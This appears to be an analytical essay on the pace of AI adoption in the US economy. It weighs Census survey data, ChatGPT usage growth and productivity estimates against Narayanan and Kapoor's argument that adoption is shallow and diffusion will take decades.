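The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function. In the five large industries that Allen compares, the new wording alone raised the reported rate by 47% to 159%, which makes growth since 2024 hard to measure. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarises the Census figures, puts the information sector at 39.7% in spring 2026, but part of the increase from 18% comes from the broader question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, under the new wording, overall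 use stayed between 17% and 20% of firms from December 2025 to early May 2026.

Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Two thirds used it to help workers with tasks, and only 2% reported reducing employment.

The same study casts doubt on the common explanation that surveys of firms disagree because some weight their results by employment. Allen attributes much of the gap between the Census figure of 18% and the Atlanta executives' 78% to the weighting of the second figure. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census data the same way, the rate rose only to 32%. The remaining 46 points must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions or which firms and managers answer.

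### The argument that adoption is shallow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticise the comparison with the personal computer, also think that counts of users exaggerate how fast AI is changing the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and changing organisations, laws and habits to benefit from them. They expect these later stages to take decades. Their main example is electricity, from which factory owners gained little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

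Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with the first results of the US survey. Headlines reported that 40% of adults used generative AI, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and an increase in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The calculation behind this is:

productivity gain = share of work hours that involve AI × gain in each of those hours

Their figures imply a gain of 25% per hour. The Report gives a range of 15% to 30% for most experiments in real workplaces. Multiplying that range by the published survey's 1% to 7% of hours gives a total gain of 0.15% to 2.1%. The upper end is about a normal year's growth in US productivity, which is not negligible for a technology that was two years old.

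The comparison with the personal computer ignores hours of use, and that objection still holds for work. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, 12% of US workers used AI daily. When the PC was about as old, 25% of workers used computers. If about half of them did so every day, the PC was ahead of AI on daily use.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people may have access to a new capability that few of them use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. Similarly, a survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that count included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from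 11% the year before.

Thinking models also weaken their case. They note that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. People didn't need years to change their habits, because OpenAI removed the need to choose. Some limits on how intensively people use AI may disappear just as quickly when companies improve their products.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram was of little use until a person's friends joined, Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. Epoch AI makes the same comparison, and the objection is fair there too. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year, which they take as a sign that it had run out of curious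 early users. But the slowdown didn't last, and ChatGPT had about 700 million users by the time GPT-5 was released.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument as it would apply when AI is much more capable. (Rishi Bommasani was also in the Report's writing group.) They call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects appear. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such delays as changeable and ask how drug testing could become faster. They are starting a research organisation, STABL, that will study how quickly AI spreads, among other things.

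Google's usage data give the argument some support. Martin, Ajmeri and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's AI products and found AI use in occupations that account for 88% of US employment, but described its penetration as "shallow".

### The argument for faster effects

In a chart of the debate over AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, places Kapoor, Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu among "the patient", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among "the alarmed". People who expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years cite continued scaling, investment, agents and the automation of AI research.

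The growth in messages per user is good evidence that most people did not try ChatGPT merely out of curiosity, since use per person should then have fallen as the novelty wore off. The earliest users did send somewhat fewer messages during 2023, but their use began to grow again in late 2024 and later passed its earlier peak. Chatterji and colleagues find growth in every group of users, whenever they signed up, and attribute it to better models and to people gradually discovering new uses. Most of the growth was outside work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also says that use "deepens" over time, but it summarises the same study, so it adds no separate evidence.

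Workers also sometimes start using AI before their employers adopt it, which factory workers couldn't do with electricity. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function.

Average use may matter less than what the heaviest users do. ChatGPT Work and Codex had 35 million weekly users in September 2026, about 3% of ChatGPT's total, but a single request to a coding agent can replace hours of work, so counting messages would miss most of what these users do with AI. Allen suggests looking at tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and notes that demand from a few fields such as software engineering might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

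AI may already have affected some jobs. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites several studies that found that, since late 2022, employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but has held steady or risen among older workers in the same occupations. Studies of total employment in the US and Denmark found no effect. Both results are possible if firms have mainly cut back on hiring beginners, though something other than AI could have caused that.

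### Evidence that would separate the two views

More data on the number of users won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect that number to rise. Even the data on daily use fit either view, because one year of growth can't show whether the trend is exponential or linear. If daily use at work keeps growing by 32% a year, half of US workers will use AI every day by early 2031. If it keeps gaining 2.9 percentage points a year, that won't happen until the end of 2038.

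Several more years of data on hours would help, especially if researchers checked people's answers against records from their computers. The Census Bureau could also repeat its questions about business functions. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades will look too long if firms quickly move from using AI in two or three functions to using it in most of them and redesign jobs around it, but about right if firms still use it mainly to draft marketing copy in 2030.

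Firms' plans suggest that much of any future effect will have to come from heavier use of AI. The Stanford lab reports a mid-2026 survey of executives in seven countries, in which only 4% of firms, on net, expected to start using AI within three years.

Productivity figures would be the most direct test of whether AI is already changing the economy. If it is, output per hour in finance and professional services should rise above its earlier trend, while construction should change much less. Small experiments can't replace this comparison. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that they usually cover narrow, well-defined tasks and often train the participants, whereas most workers have to find out for themselves where AI helps. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) adds that firms may have to clean up their data and redesign their workflows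 first. If this work explains the delay, productivity should rise earliest in firms that have already done it, and researchers could look for this years before it shows in national statistics.
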